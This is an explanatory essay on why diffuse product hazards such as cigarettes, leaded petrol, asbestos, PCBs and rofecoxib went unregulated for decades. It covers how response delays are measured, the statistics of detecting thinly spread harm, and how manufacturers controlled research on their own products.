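# Why diffuse product hazards went unregulated for decades, and what predicts a faster response

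## What a diffuse product hazard is and how delay is measured

A diffuse product hazard is a widely sold product whose harm spreads over many people, each of whom bears a small or uncertain share that is hard to trace to the product. Examples include cigarettes, leaded petrol, asbestos and PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, a family of very durable fluorine compounds found in non-stick and waterproof coatings). Governments left all four on sale for decades after scientists or inspectors had given serious warning, but dealt with some other dangerous products within months. Explaining the difference requires a consistent measure of how long each response took, which is harder to produce than subtracting one year from another.

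The harm from a diffuse hazard is hard to trace to the product without statistics. A worker who fits asbestos insulation, for example, may die of lung cancer thirty years later, after several other jobs and perhaps a lifetime of smoking. An acute hazard, such as a steam boiler that explodes, injures particular people at a known moment and leaves wreckage that an engineer can examine, so nobody needs statistics to connect the injuries with the boiler.

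A hazard's latency is the time between exposure and the appearance of harm. *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), a collection of case histories for the European Environment Agency (the EU's environmental information body), describes long latency as a "pipeline" because by the time the first victims fall ill, decades of further illness are already on the way and no ban can stop them. The same volume notes that the latency of cholera is a matter of hours. In September 1854 the London physician John Snow linked an outbreak to a public water pump and recommended removing its handle, and the authorities did so the next day. The latency of asbestos disease is 10 to 40 years.

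The burden of proof determines whether the regulator must show that a product is unsafe or the maker must show that it is safe. The maker bears this burden under pre-market approval, where nobody may sell a product until an authority has accepted evidence of its safety. A binding restriction is a legally enforceable limit, ban, warning or withdrawal. A company's voluntary promise does not count, even if the company keeps it.

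### Five dates in the history of a hazard

Five dates divide the history of a hazard. The launch is the start of commercial sale. The first credible warning is the first published or officially received evidence that a competent reader of the time had reason to take seriously. A manufacturer's unpublished studies therefore do not count, although they may show that the maker knew earlier than anyone else. Scientific acceptance comes when leading expert bodies, or a government's own scientists, state that the product causes the harm. This date is the least precise of the five because experts rarely change their minds all at once. The last two dates are the first binding restriction and the point at which exposure falls, which can occur in either order. The response delay is the time from the first credible warning to the first binding restriction.

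The measured delay for cigarettes depends heavily on the choice of end point. In 1950, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. Official acceptance could be dated to 1957, when the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, told a congressional hearing that excessive smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, according to testimony reproduced in FAMRI's *A History of Warning Labels and Packaging Policies*. The more usual date is 11 January 1964, when his successor, Luther Terry, released the report that made this the government's settled position, according to Duke University Libraries' *The Surgeon General, 1960s*. Congress passed a law requiring a warning on every packet in July 1965, and it took effect on 1 January 1966, according to the U.S. Code.

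The label law came 15 years after the 1950 studies, but it required only a printed warning and did not regulate the cigarette itself. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products, including the power to set standards for their contents, in 2009, 59 years after the studies. Both figures are correct, so a writer can make the American response look tolerable or scandalous by choosing which one to report.

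Measuring exposure gives a third estimate of the delay. According to *Achievements in Public Health* (1999), by the CDC, the US public health agency, American cigarette consumption peaked in early 1963 at 4,345 per head a year, then took 35 years to fall 48 per cent, to 2,261 in 1998. The peak came more than two years before Congress passed the label law, so the law cannot have started the decline.

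### PCBs, date by date

The measured delay can depend as much on the start point as on the end point. PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls) are oily or waxy chlorine compounds that insulate well and resist heat, so industry used them mainly in transformers and capacitors, but also in paints, sealants and carbonless copy paper. Mass production began in 1929.

In 1936 several workers at the Halowax Corporation in New York, who handled PCBs and related chemicals called chlorinated naphthalenes, developed chloracne, a painful and disfiguring skin disease. Three died, and autopsies on two of them revealed severe liver damage. Halowax asked Cecil Drinker of Harvard University to investigate, and he found the same damage in rats. He presented his results at a meeting in 1937, according to the PCB chapter of the 2001 European Environment Agency collection that also contains *Asbestos*. Monsanto, the American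 producer of PCBs, sent representatives, as did General Electric, the US Public Health Service and two state health departments. Drinker published his results the same year. They did not prove that PCBs were the cause, since the workers had handled more than one chemical, but they meet the definition of a credible warning because officials had received them and any specialist could read them.

No government restricted PCBs for the next 35 years. The second warning came in 1966, when the Swedish chemist Søren Jensen, looking for the pesticide DDT, found unknown molecules in the muscle of white-tailed sea eagles. He needed two years to show that they were PCBs, and published in 1969. In 1968, about 1,800 people in Japan ate rice oil contaminated with PCBs, probably from a leaking heating pipe in the factory, and many became seriously ill.

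Monsanto responded publicly that the source of the residues in marine life was not yet known. In its internal "Pollution abatement plan" of 1969, the company conceded that the problem involved the whole United States, Canada and parts of Europe. It ruled out ending production because profits would cease and liability would "soar". In 1971 it voluntarily restricted its range to mixtures with less chlorine, on the theory that these were less toxic. That theory was soon shown to be too simple.

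Binding rules on PCBs followed at different speeds in different countries. Sweden banned "open" uses such as paints and sealants in 1972. *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants* (Hens and Hens, 2017) dates Japan's total ban to the same year. PCBs were the only chemicals to which the US Congress gave their own section in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Under that act, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned their manufacture but let existing enclosed electrical equipment stay in service (EPA, 1979). Some eastern European countries kept producing PCBs on a large scale until the mid-1980s.

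The response to PCBs took 35 years in Sweden and 39 in the United States if counted from Drinker's 1937 paper, but three and seven years if counted from Jensen's 1969 paper. Drinker's paper concerned harm to people who handled the chemical at work, while Jensen's concerned harm to a food chain that ended in people who had never heard of it. For comparing products, 1937 seems the better starting point because the paper already dealt with injury to human beings, though counting from 1969 makes PCBs a fairly quick case.

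Hens and Hens report that estimated daily intake in industrialised countries fell from 0.03 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in 1978 to less than 0.001 by 1991, though it was much higher for people who ate fish from badly polluted waters such as the Great Lakes. The hazard has outlasted production because the compounds barely break down, and much of the about 1.5 million tonnes made outside China and the Soviet Union by 1988 has escaped beyond recovery.

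### Nine cases compared

The table applies the same scheme to nine products. Among them, CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are spray-can and refrigerator gases that destroy the ozone layer, and vinyl chloride is the gas from which manufacturers make PVC plastic. Elixir Sulfanilamide was an American liquid medicine with a poisonous solvent, and thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The dates for asbestos, PCBs and CFCs come largely from the European Environment Agency's chronologies, and the others are the dates of the publications, notices and laws themselves. Where the table gives only years, a delay may be off by up to a year.

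| Product | First credible warning | First binding national restriction | Response delay | A later, stricter measure | Delay to that measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1950, US and UK | 1965, US (label) | 15 years | 2009, US (FDA authority) | 59 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1925, US | 1973, US (lead limits) | 48 years | 1996, US (road-fuel ban) | 71 years |
| Asbestos | 1898, UK | 1931, UK (factory dust) | 33 years | 1999, UK (ban) | 101 years |
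| PCBs | 1937, US | 1976, US (statute) | 39 years | 1979, US (manufacturing ban) | 42 years |
| PFAS | 1998, US (notice to EPA) | 2002, US (limits on new uses of some PFAS) | 4 years | 2024, US (drinking-water limits) | 26 years |
| CFCs | 1974, US | 1977, US (aerosols) | 3 years | 1987, international (Montreal Protocol) | 13 years |
| Vinyl chloride | 1971, Italy (rat tumours) | 1974, US (workplace limit) | 3 years | – | – |
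| Elixir Sulfanilamide | October 1937, US | October 1937, US (seizures) | Under a month | June 1938, US (new drug law) | 8 months |
| Thalidomide (birth defects) | November 1961, West Germany | October 1962, US (new drug law) | 11 months | 1976, West Germany (new drug law) | 15 years |

Several rows would change if a different, equally reasonable start or end date were chosen. The response to PFAS appears quick only because the delay is measured from an official notice in 1998, half a century after the first products, to a rule that covered a small part of the family. The delay for vinyl chloride would drop from three years to under three months if it were measured from the cancer deaths that an American manufacturer reported in January 1974. The German maker of thalidomide withdrew the drug within days, but voluntarily, so the first binding measure listed is a law in a country that had never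 approved it.

Even the ranking of hazards by delay depends on which regulatory step is measured. Järvholm and Burdorf (2024), in *Asbestos and disease*, judge that measures against asbestos came much more slowly than those against PCBs or PFAS. Bans took 101 years for asbestos and 42 for PCBs, but the first binding restriction took slightly less time for asbestos. That early restriction may mean little, because the British rules of 1931 covered only dust in manufacturing and the authorities enforced them poorly. Use can also fall without a total ban. Järvholm and Burdorf note that the US has none, yet its asbestos consumption fell from around 800,000 tons in 1973 to 290 tons in 2022.

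### The "Late lessons" reports and the problem of selection

The most ambitious collections of such histories are two reports from the European Environment Agency. For the 2001 report, *Late lessons from early warnings*, the editors chose fourteen well-known hazards to workers, the public and the environment, including asbestos, PCBs, CFCs, benzene and "mad cow" disease. They wanted cases where enough was known about the damage by then to judge how governments had behaved. Each author answered four questions. When did the first credible scientific warning come? What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, and when? What costs and benefits followed, and for whom? What could later decision-makers learn?

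The editors asked for judgements in "the spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight. This is hard to do, and most of the authors had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote on CFCs, had helped discover the ozone hole, and Peter Infante, who wrote on benzene, had spent years trying to reduce workers' exposure to it. They knew the material better than almost anyone else but were not neutral, which the editors disclosed.

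In most cases the authors found that years or decades passed between warning and effective action, and in some cases more than a century. *Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency's closing chapter, attributes the delay partly to information that never reached the right officials and partly to officials who discounted what they had. It recommends long-term monitoring, regulators who are independent of interested parties, and action on "reasonable grounds for concern". The preface says a lack of political will seems to have mattered more than a lack of trusted information. The authors had least to offer on the question about costs and benefits, since most were technical experts and not economists.

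The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, vinyl chloride, second-hand tobacco smoke and DDT, as well as newer technologies whose harm was still in dispute. The agency took advice on the choice of topics from an advisory board, its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental health specialists. The authors now worked through seven questions, and outside experts reviewed the chapters. The editors concluded from the health cases that the evidence had justified much earlier action, that businesses had been slow and sometimes obstructive, and that independent research had been valuable. The agency also listed general barriers to action, such as short political and financial horizons and institutions that favour the status quo.

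These explanations of delay are plausible, but the collections cannot establish them because they lack fast cases for comparison. Every 2001 case was what the editors called a "false negative", meaning a product or activity that governments took to be harmless until evidence of harm emerged. Suppose manufacturers fought regulation in twelve of fourteen slow cases. If they also fought it in twelve of fourteen fast cases, their resistance would not explain the difference in speed. The 2001 editors mention thalidomide, which had one of the quickest responses in the table, as one of the disasters they did not examine.

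Hindsight also distorts the sample. People tend to forget warnings that came to nothing, so the ones they remember look more credible than they did at the time. Aware of this problem, the editors invited industry representatives to propose cases of needless regulation, but found none convincing. The 2013 volume added a chapter on false alarms, which identified four genuine false alarms among 88 claimed. The sample also cannot include products whose harm nobody has yet recognised, and some of the longest delays may involve those products.

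Comparing countries that faced the same product avoids part of the problem. In the late 1970s the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden moved against CFCs in spray cans. The European Community waited until 1980, then froze production capacity well above what most plants were using and asked for a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use. The chemical and the published science were the same on both sides of the Atlantic. Farman, in the European Environment Agency's chapter on the ozone layer, points to public pressure, noting that American campaigners had already mobilised over the threat from supersonic aircraft while European groups were busy with acid rain. This comparison provides better evidence about causes than another late case would, although the two continents differed in many other ways.

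The fast cases in the table serve the same purpose and need the same caution, because they were chosen for being fast. Stronger evidence has to come from samples chosen without regard to how quickly anyone acted, which statistical studies of regulation try to use.

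## Why thinly spread harm is hard to detect

A government can respond to a diffuse hazard only after somebody notices the harm in the statistics. That requires a count of cases, which depends on doctors making the right diagnosis and an office collecting the results. It also requires a group of unexposed people in whom to measure the background rate, which is how often the same harm occurs without exposure, and a record of who used the product or worked with it. Finally, enough time must have passed for the harm to appear.

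The records needed to detect thinly spread harm can be missing or poor. China, India and Russia have been among the world's largest users of asbestos, which causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Yet none of them reported any mesothelioma deaths to the World Health Organization's mortality database for 1998 to 2017. Exposure records can be just as poor. The physician Philip Landrigan noted in a 1997 commentary for the CDC that, for most diseases, a case caused by work looks the same as any other. A doctor who does not ask about a patient's past jobs will therefore miss the connection.

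### The arithmetic of detection

Relative risk is the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. Let N be the number of people exposed, p0 the background rate and RR the relative risk. Then:

Expected cases without the product = N × p0

Excess cases = N × p0 × (RR − 1)

The size of the excess does not settle whether anyone will notice it, because the number of cases also varies by chance. If cases occur independently, that variation is typically about the square root of the expected number. This gives a rough measure of how visible the harm is:

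Signal ≈ excess cases ÷ √(expected cases)

A signal of 2 is a common threshold for taking an excess seriously, because chance alone produces a signal at least that high only about 2 per cent of the time. The table applies the formulas to two imaginary products, each with 100,000 users.

| | Product that causes a rare disease | Product that causes a common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
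| Relative risk | 100 | 1.05 |
| Expected cases | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Actual cases | 10 | 1,050 |
| Excess cases | 9.9 | 50 |
| Signal | about 31 | about 1.6 |
| Share of cases due to the product | 99% | about 5% |

The product that causes the common disease harms five times as many people, but nobody can detect the harm. Chance alone would produce 50 or more extra cases of the common disease about 6 per cent of the time. The square-root formula is crude for the rare disease because the expected number of cases is so small, but an exact calculation puts the probability of ten cases arising by chance below one in a million billion. A doctor who knew the figures could blame the product for almost any case of the rare disease. Only one in 21 patients with the common disease has it because of the product, and nothing distinguishes that patient from the other 20.

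Studying more people strengthens the signal only slowly. Raising the signal for the common disease from 1.6 to 2 would take 160,000 users, and raising it to 3 would take 360,000. Halving the extra risk quadruples the number required. These figures assume the observer knows the background rate exactly. If the observer estimates it from a comparison group of 100,000 non-users, chance affects that group's count too, and the signal drops from 1.6 to about 1.1.

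Studying more people does not remove bias. Suppose the users were slightly older than the non-users and would have fallen ill at a rate of 1.05 per cent anyway. The excess would still be 50, even though the product was harmless. A small difference in age, income or smoking can produce a relative risk of 1.05, but almost no such difference could produce one of 100.

### Vinyl chloride and a signature disease

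A signature disease is so rare without a particular exposure that even a few cases point to the cause. Angiosarcoma of the liver, a deadly cancer of the blood vessels, is a signature disease of vinyl chloride exposure. Between September 1967 and December 1973, doctors diagnosed it in four men from one section of a B.F. Goodrich plant near Louisville, Kentucky, where about 270 people turned the gas into PVC. According to CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974), the United States had about 25 cases a year. At that rate, 270 people would be expected to have about 0.0002 cases in six years. None of the four men had ever been exposed to thorium dioxide or arsenic, the two substances already known to cause the tumour.

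Even so, more than six years passed between the first diagnosis and the public report. Doctors had diagnosed two of the men with cirrhosis and found the cancer only at autopsy. The plant's physician, John Creech, and the company's medical director found the link when they realised that the patients had all worked in the same department. A hospital doctor who treated one of them would have seen only an unusual tumour.

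The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, then moved quickly. It learned of the deaths on 22 January 1974 and held a hearing on 15 February. On 5 April it cut the limit on vinyl chloride in workplace air from 500 parts per million to 50, as OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974) records. In October it issued a permanent limit of 1 part per million, averaged over the working day. The industry sued and lost in January 1975. The court "was presented with dead bodies, and it acted decisively", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975).

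Animal evidence, as well as the human cases, contributed to this speed. The Italian scientist Cesare Maltoni had found the same liver tumour in rats at 250 parts per million, half the legal limit, and he testified at the February hearing. Soffritti, Sass and colleagues report in *Vinyl chloride*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, that manufacturers had known of his results since 1972 but had signed an agreement to keep them secret. Another Italian scientist, P. L. Viola, had published evidence of tumours in rats by 1971, but Falk and Carter, of the CDC, write that few people accepted that the gas caused cancer until the Goodrich cases became public. OSHA acted even though an industry-sponsored study put the cost of the rule above $25 billion. A later analysis found that compliance had cost $278 million.

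Vinyl chloride's suspected links to more common cancers are a closer comparison, because the chemical and the workers were the same. In 1979 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer associated vinyl chloride with cancers of the brain and lung as well as the liver. An industry-funded study reported an excess of brain cancer among exposed workers in 1991, but two of the researchers retracted that conclusion in 1993 at the industry's request. In 2010 a chemical company's experts were still contesting the link in court. Vinyl chloride may not cause brain cancer, but brain tumours are common enough that a handful of cases could not settle the question the way four cases had for liver tumours.

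Early studies of vinyl workers also show how a poor comparison can hide harm. In 1974 an industry-commissioned study reported that these workers died at 75 per cent of the rate for American men in general. But the general population includes men too ill to work, so employed men normally have a lower death rate, a pattern known as the "healthy worker effect". Soffritti and colleagues put the normal rate for a workforce with no special hazard at 75 to 80 per cent of the general rate. The 1974 study also left out about three-quarters of the workers with the longest exposure and included recruits with only a year or two. When Joseph Wagoner, an independent investigator, counted only workers with more than 15 years of exposure, he found 57 per cent more cancer deaths than expected.

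Dow Chemical argued that exposure below 200 parts per million was safe because none of 335 of its workers had developed cancer in seven years. OSHA replied that the group was too small and omitted many long-serving workers. By a standard rule of thumb, if a study of n people finds no cases, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. For 335 workers that is nearly 1 per cent, a very high risk of a fatal cancer.

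### Rofecoxib and ordinary heart attacks

The painkiller rofecoxib, which the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the rate of heart attacks. More than 80 million people took it between May 1999 and September 2004. Many were older patients with arthritis, among whom heart attacks are common even without the drug, so a doctor had little reason to blame it for any particular one.

The first strong evidence came from Merck's VIGOR trial, whose results reached the FDA in June 2000. The trial compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut. But 0.5 per cent of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 20 heart attacks compared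 with 4, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. Rofecoxib stayed on sale, and its label carried a warning from April 2002. A second trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people over three years to see whether the drug prevented colon polyps. It recorded 45 cardiovascular events in the rofecoxib group and 25 in the placebo group. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

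Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death in patients treated*, tested both explanations with the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan with six million members. They compared 8,143 people who had suffered serious heart disease with about 31,500 similar members who had not. High-dose rofecoxib carried about 3.6 times the risk of celecoxib, a rival drug of the same type, while standard doses carried about 1.5 times. Naproxen gave no protection. Yet only 68 of the 8,143 patients had been taking rofecoxib at the time, and only ten of those were on a high dose. The result for standard doses narrowly missed statistical significance, even though the study drew on 1.4 million painkiller users.

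Graham and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They used a total of 106.7 million prescriptions, 17.6 per cent of them for high doses. They took relative risks of 5 for high doses and 2 for standard doses from Merck's trials, and background rates of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year from earlier studies. These figures give their range if the average prescription lasted about 25 days.

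The estimate depends heavily on the relative risks used. In the study's own Californian data, the risks compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers were lower, about 3.0 for high doses and 1.2 for standard doses, which would reduce the total to roughly 31,000 to 49,000. Either way, rofecoxib injured far more people than the vinyl chloride plants did. An industry registry recorded 103 liver angiosarcomas among exposed workers worldwide between 1974 and 1983.

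Rofecoxib was withdrawn four years after the first trial evidence of harm, a short delay compared with those for asbestos or leaded petrol. But as a prescription drug, it had the benefit of randomised trials, which nobody runs on cigarettes or insulation boards.

### Long latency and universal exposure

Mesothelioma usually appears some 30 to 40 years after exposure to asbestos. A study of workers in their tenth year on the job would therefore have found almost no cases, even if many of those workers would later die of the disease. Because of this delay, a signature disease does not guarantee a fast response. Järvholm and Burdorf report that work with asbestos accounts for more than 90 per cent of mesothelioma cases, which makes the disease about as clear a marker as liver angiosarcoma. But researchers established the connection only in the 1960s, through cases near South African mines and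 studies of American insulation workers. By then, industry had been using asbestos on a large scale for decades.

Latency makes it equally hard to see whether a restriction has worked. Swedish men who started work after the country's asbestos ban had a lower risk of mesothelioma, but an analysis could show this only 30 years after the ban. In the United States, asbestos use peaked in 1973, yet mesothelioma deaths were still rising in 2008–2012 and fell slightly over the next five years. Järvholm and Burdorf note that any fall in lung cancer will be much harder to attribute to a ban, because smoking and radon also cause lung cancer.

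Exposure that reaches everyone removes the comparison group. Suppose that, compared with no exposure, ordinary exposure to a pollutant raises the risk of a disease by half and heavy exposure doubles it. A researcher who compares the two exposed groups will calculate a relative risk of 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33, and will underestimate the harm from heavy exposure. The comparison will miss the harm from ordinary exposure, which is already part of the background rate. If everyone had the same exposure, the relative risk would be 1.

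In some places, asbestos came close to leaving researchers with no unexposed group for comparison. Finnish researchers found measurable fibres in the lungs of about 20 per cent of men who had probably never worked with it. Lead from petrol was a clearer example, since nearly everyone breathed it. In such cases, researchers can compare people with heavier and lighter exposure, or people before and after a restriction. Järvholm and Burdorf suggest examining the lungs of people born after the asbestos bans.

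### Registries and linked records

A disease registry collects every diagnosis in a region, so investigators can search decades of cases in weeks. Connecticut already had a cancer registry in 1974. By that June, investigators had identified eight reports of liver angiosarcoma since 1935, according to CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver* (1974). Pathologists had confirmed six of them, and two patients appeared to have worked with PVC. A registry lets investigators count cases and calculate a background rate, but it may not record what the patients were exposed to.

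For medicines, regulators have relied mainly on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. This works best when the illness is unusual, as with the birth defects from thalidomide. It works badly for common illnesses such as heart attacks, because doctors do not suspect the drug. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) found that the World Health Organization's international database received its first report of a heart attack on rofecoxib in late 2003. The reports crossed the usual statistical threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had left the market. Of the 2,422 reports that eventually arrived, 93 per cent concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal.

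Linking each patient's prescriptions to later diagnoses avoids this dependence on suspicion. Patadia and colleagues went back to seven European databases covering 30 million people and found that a strong association between rofecoxib and heart attacks was detectable as early as the third quarter of 2000. That date is probably too optimistic, because their method did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users, and they acknowledge that a real surveillance system would have received the data six months to a year late.

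British records suggest a somewhat later date. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,218 rofecoxib users who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. A clear association emerged after three years of sales when these patients were compared with similar users who had not, and after two years when each patient's use of the drug just before the event was compared with the same patient's use in earlier months. The second method removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as sex or a family history of heart disease, but it exaggerates the risk while a drug's sales are growing, as rofecoxib's were. A Danish study cited in the paper gave similar results of 1.5 and 3.5 years, depending on the method.

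Together, these reconstructions make it likely that linked records could have revealed the danger at least a year before the withdrawal, and perhaps three. But the researchers already knew which drug and which disease to examine. A system that screened 1,000 harmless drug-disease pairs at a signal threshold of 2 would raise about 23 false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

The FDA created such a system, Sentinel, in 2008, and by 2016 it held data on 178 million members of health plans. These systems have made it much easier to detect common, serious illnesses that follow soon after a prescription. They help much less with products that people get without one. The British database does not record painkillers bought over the counter, dust in a workshop or chemicals in drinking water. For industrial chemicals, the manufacturer often held the best record of who was exposed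 and to how much.

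## How manufacturers controlled research on their own products

A manufacturer that holds the only exposure records can decide who studies them and who sees the results. Makers of leaded petrol paid for nearly all the research on lead in the human body, so their own expert became the leading authority. Makers of PFAS tested their chemicals and kept many of the results to themselves. Cigarette companies could not dominate the research or hide the results, because independent doctors had already published the case against smoking. They instead paid for research that would keep the question open.

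### Leaded petrol and a monopoly of expertise

In the early 1920s, engineers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, which occurs when petrol ignites too early. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and the next year General Motors and its partners set up the Ethyl Corporation to market it. The label did not mention lead, which physicians had known to be poisonous since Roman times.

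William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces what followed through surviving letters. The director of the division that would have done the investigation objected that it might take a year, and recommended relying on the industry for data. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked DuPont's chairman whether the companies had considered the risk to the public. Thomas Midgley, who had led the discovery of the additive, answered for them. He admitted that they had no experimental data, but said he expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

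General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. In June 1924 the company obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation asked for the right to approve them, and the bureau agreed, which gave Ethyl a veto over a government study. Bureau staff even avoided the word "lead" in their internal letters, in case one reached the newspapers.

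Of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that processed the lead additive for petrol, five died and 35 fell severely ill in late October 1924. A supervisor told reporters that the men had probably gone insane from working too hard. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol.

The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that leaded petrol did not endanger the public. Cecil Drinker of Harvard, who would give the first warning about PCBs twelve years later, called the report inadequate. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) reports that he and other critics thought the bureau had used too few animals and exposed them too briefly. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, nevertheless vouched for the fuel's "complete safety" in an unsigned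 editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health*.

The companies suspended sales in May 1925, and Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May. The industry's case depended on separating the factory deaths from the effects of exhaust. The deaths were acute poisonings, and Ethyl promised to take better precautions, which could prevent more of them. Nobody knew how small amounts of lead would affect the public over decades.

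Robert Kehoe, a 31-year-old physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, told the conference that the companies would stop distribution at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard". But he argued that nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) treats this speech as the model for the industry's defence over the next four decades.

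Several public health experts wanted the opposite rule. A New York hospital doctor argued that leaded petrol was under suspicion and should stay off the market until it was shown to be safe. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that an employer could control conditions in a factory, but asked "how can you control the whole country?" The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted in April that poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded petrol would be used almost everywhere before the public noticed, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. But the critics had no measurements of harm to the public. Most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from the study General Motors had financed.

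A committee of seven experts then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. In January 1926 it reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled the fuel's use. It also warned that wider use might create worse conditions than those it had studied, and that small amounts of lead stored in the body over years might cause chronic disease. It urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service instead took Kehoe's advice to let the industry conduct and pay for further studies. For the next 40 years, Needleman and Gee write, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors paid for every study of the additive.

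Under this arrangement, Kehoe's promise carried little risk for the companies. They had to withdraw the product only if someone proved harm, and they now paid for almost all the research that could have proved it. If leaded petrol was dangerous, proving it would take decades, and the public would suffer the harm in the meantime.

The industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year. He became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation while holding a professorship, and also served as president of the American Industrial Hygiene Association. He described his laboratory as the only source of new information on safe levels of lead, which was nearly true.

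Kehoe's central claim was that lead is a normal part of the human body. At a plant in Dayton, Ohio, he first compared men who handled the additive with men who did not, and found lead in both groups. Critics at the 1925 conference objected that anyone in the plant might have breathed the fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted the point and looked for unexposed people in a farming village outside Mexico City, where he found lead again. But the villagers ate from pottery that contained lead. Needleman (1998) reports in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that Kehoe measured the lead in the dishes and dismissed it.

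Kehoe concluded from experiments on volunteers that the body normally excretes as much lead as it takes in. He held that young children were not at risk of poisoning below 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and that air was safe with up to about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. He may well have believed all of this. Other scientists saw the flaw in his comparison groups from the start, but none of them had the money to repeat the measurements properly.

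### Patterson, Needleman and the end of leaded petrol

The first effective challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geologist at the California Institute of Technology. He was measuring lead isotopes to calculate the age of the Earth when he found that stray lead was contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, then used it to measure lead in Greenland ice, deep-sea fish and ancient mummies.

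In a 1965 paper, Patterson argued that Kehoe had mistaken what was typical for what was natural. He estimated that the air had contained 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre before industry, compared with more than 1 microgram in American cities, a 2,000-fold increase. He put the amount of lead in American bodies at about 100 times the natural level, while Needleman and Gee put it at about 600 times. On either estimate, Kehoe's "unexposed" villagers and factory workers were heavily contaminated, so comparisons with them would have hidden much of the harm.

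The journal asked Kehoe to review the paper. He recommended accepting it so that other scientists could see its faults, and called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field. In a 1992 letter to Needleman, Patterson wrote that representatives of the Ethyl Corporation had offered him research money for results "favorable to their cause", and that he then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. The evidence for both claims is his own recollection, long after the events.

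Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, junior EPA officials who drafted the first health-based limits on lead in petrol, described similar pressure. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009), they recall that a lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better-paid job in early 1972, and that industry representatives met the agency's head to try to discredit Bridbord.

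By then Kehoe's authority had weakened. At a Senate hearing in 1966 he said there was "not the slightest evidence" that drivers or petrol station attendants were taking in more lead from the air than in 1937. Patterson testified a week later and cited figures from a national air-sampling network that showed lead rising in Kehoe's own city, Cincinnati. He also rejected the idea of a threshold, saying that classical lead poisoning was the extreme end of a continuous range of effects.

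The industry still influenced expert opinion. In 1970 the EPA commissioned a report on airborne lead from the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The council made Kehoe a consultant and left out Patterson and three other experienced lead researchers. The EPA concluded that the panel was not independent enough, and the agency did not base its health assessment on the report.

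The EPA did not rely on Patterson's work either, because it could not easily translate his measurements into a limit for petrol and expected the industry to attack them in court. It used newer studies of lead in dirt and household dust, including work by Philip Landrigan and other CDC scientists around a smelter in El Paso, Texas. In December 1973 it ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol, intended to cut lead emissions from vehicles by 60 to 65 per cent by 1980. The industry sued, but an appeals court upheld the rule in 1976.

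Independent science was only one reason lead was removed from petrol. In 1970 General Motors announced that its new cars would have catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The country would therefore have needed lead-free petrol for new cars even if nobody had shown that lead in exhaust harmed people. The health rule sped up the removal by also covering petrol for older cars.

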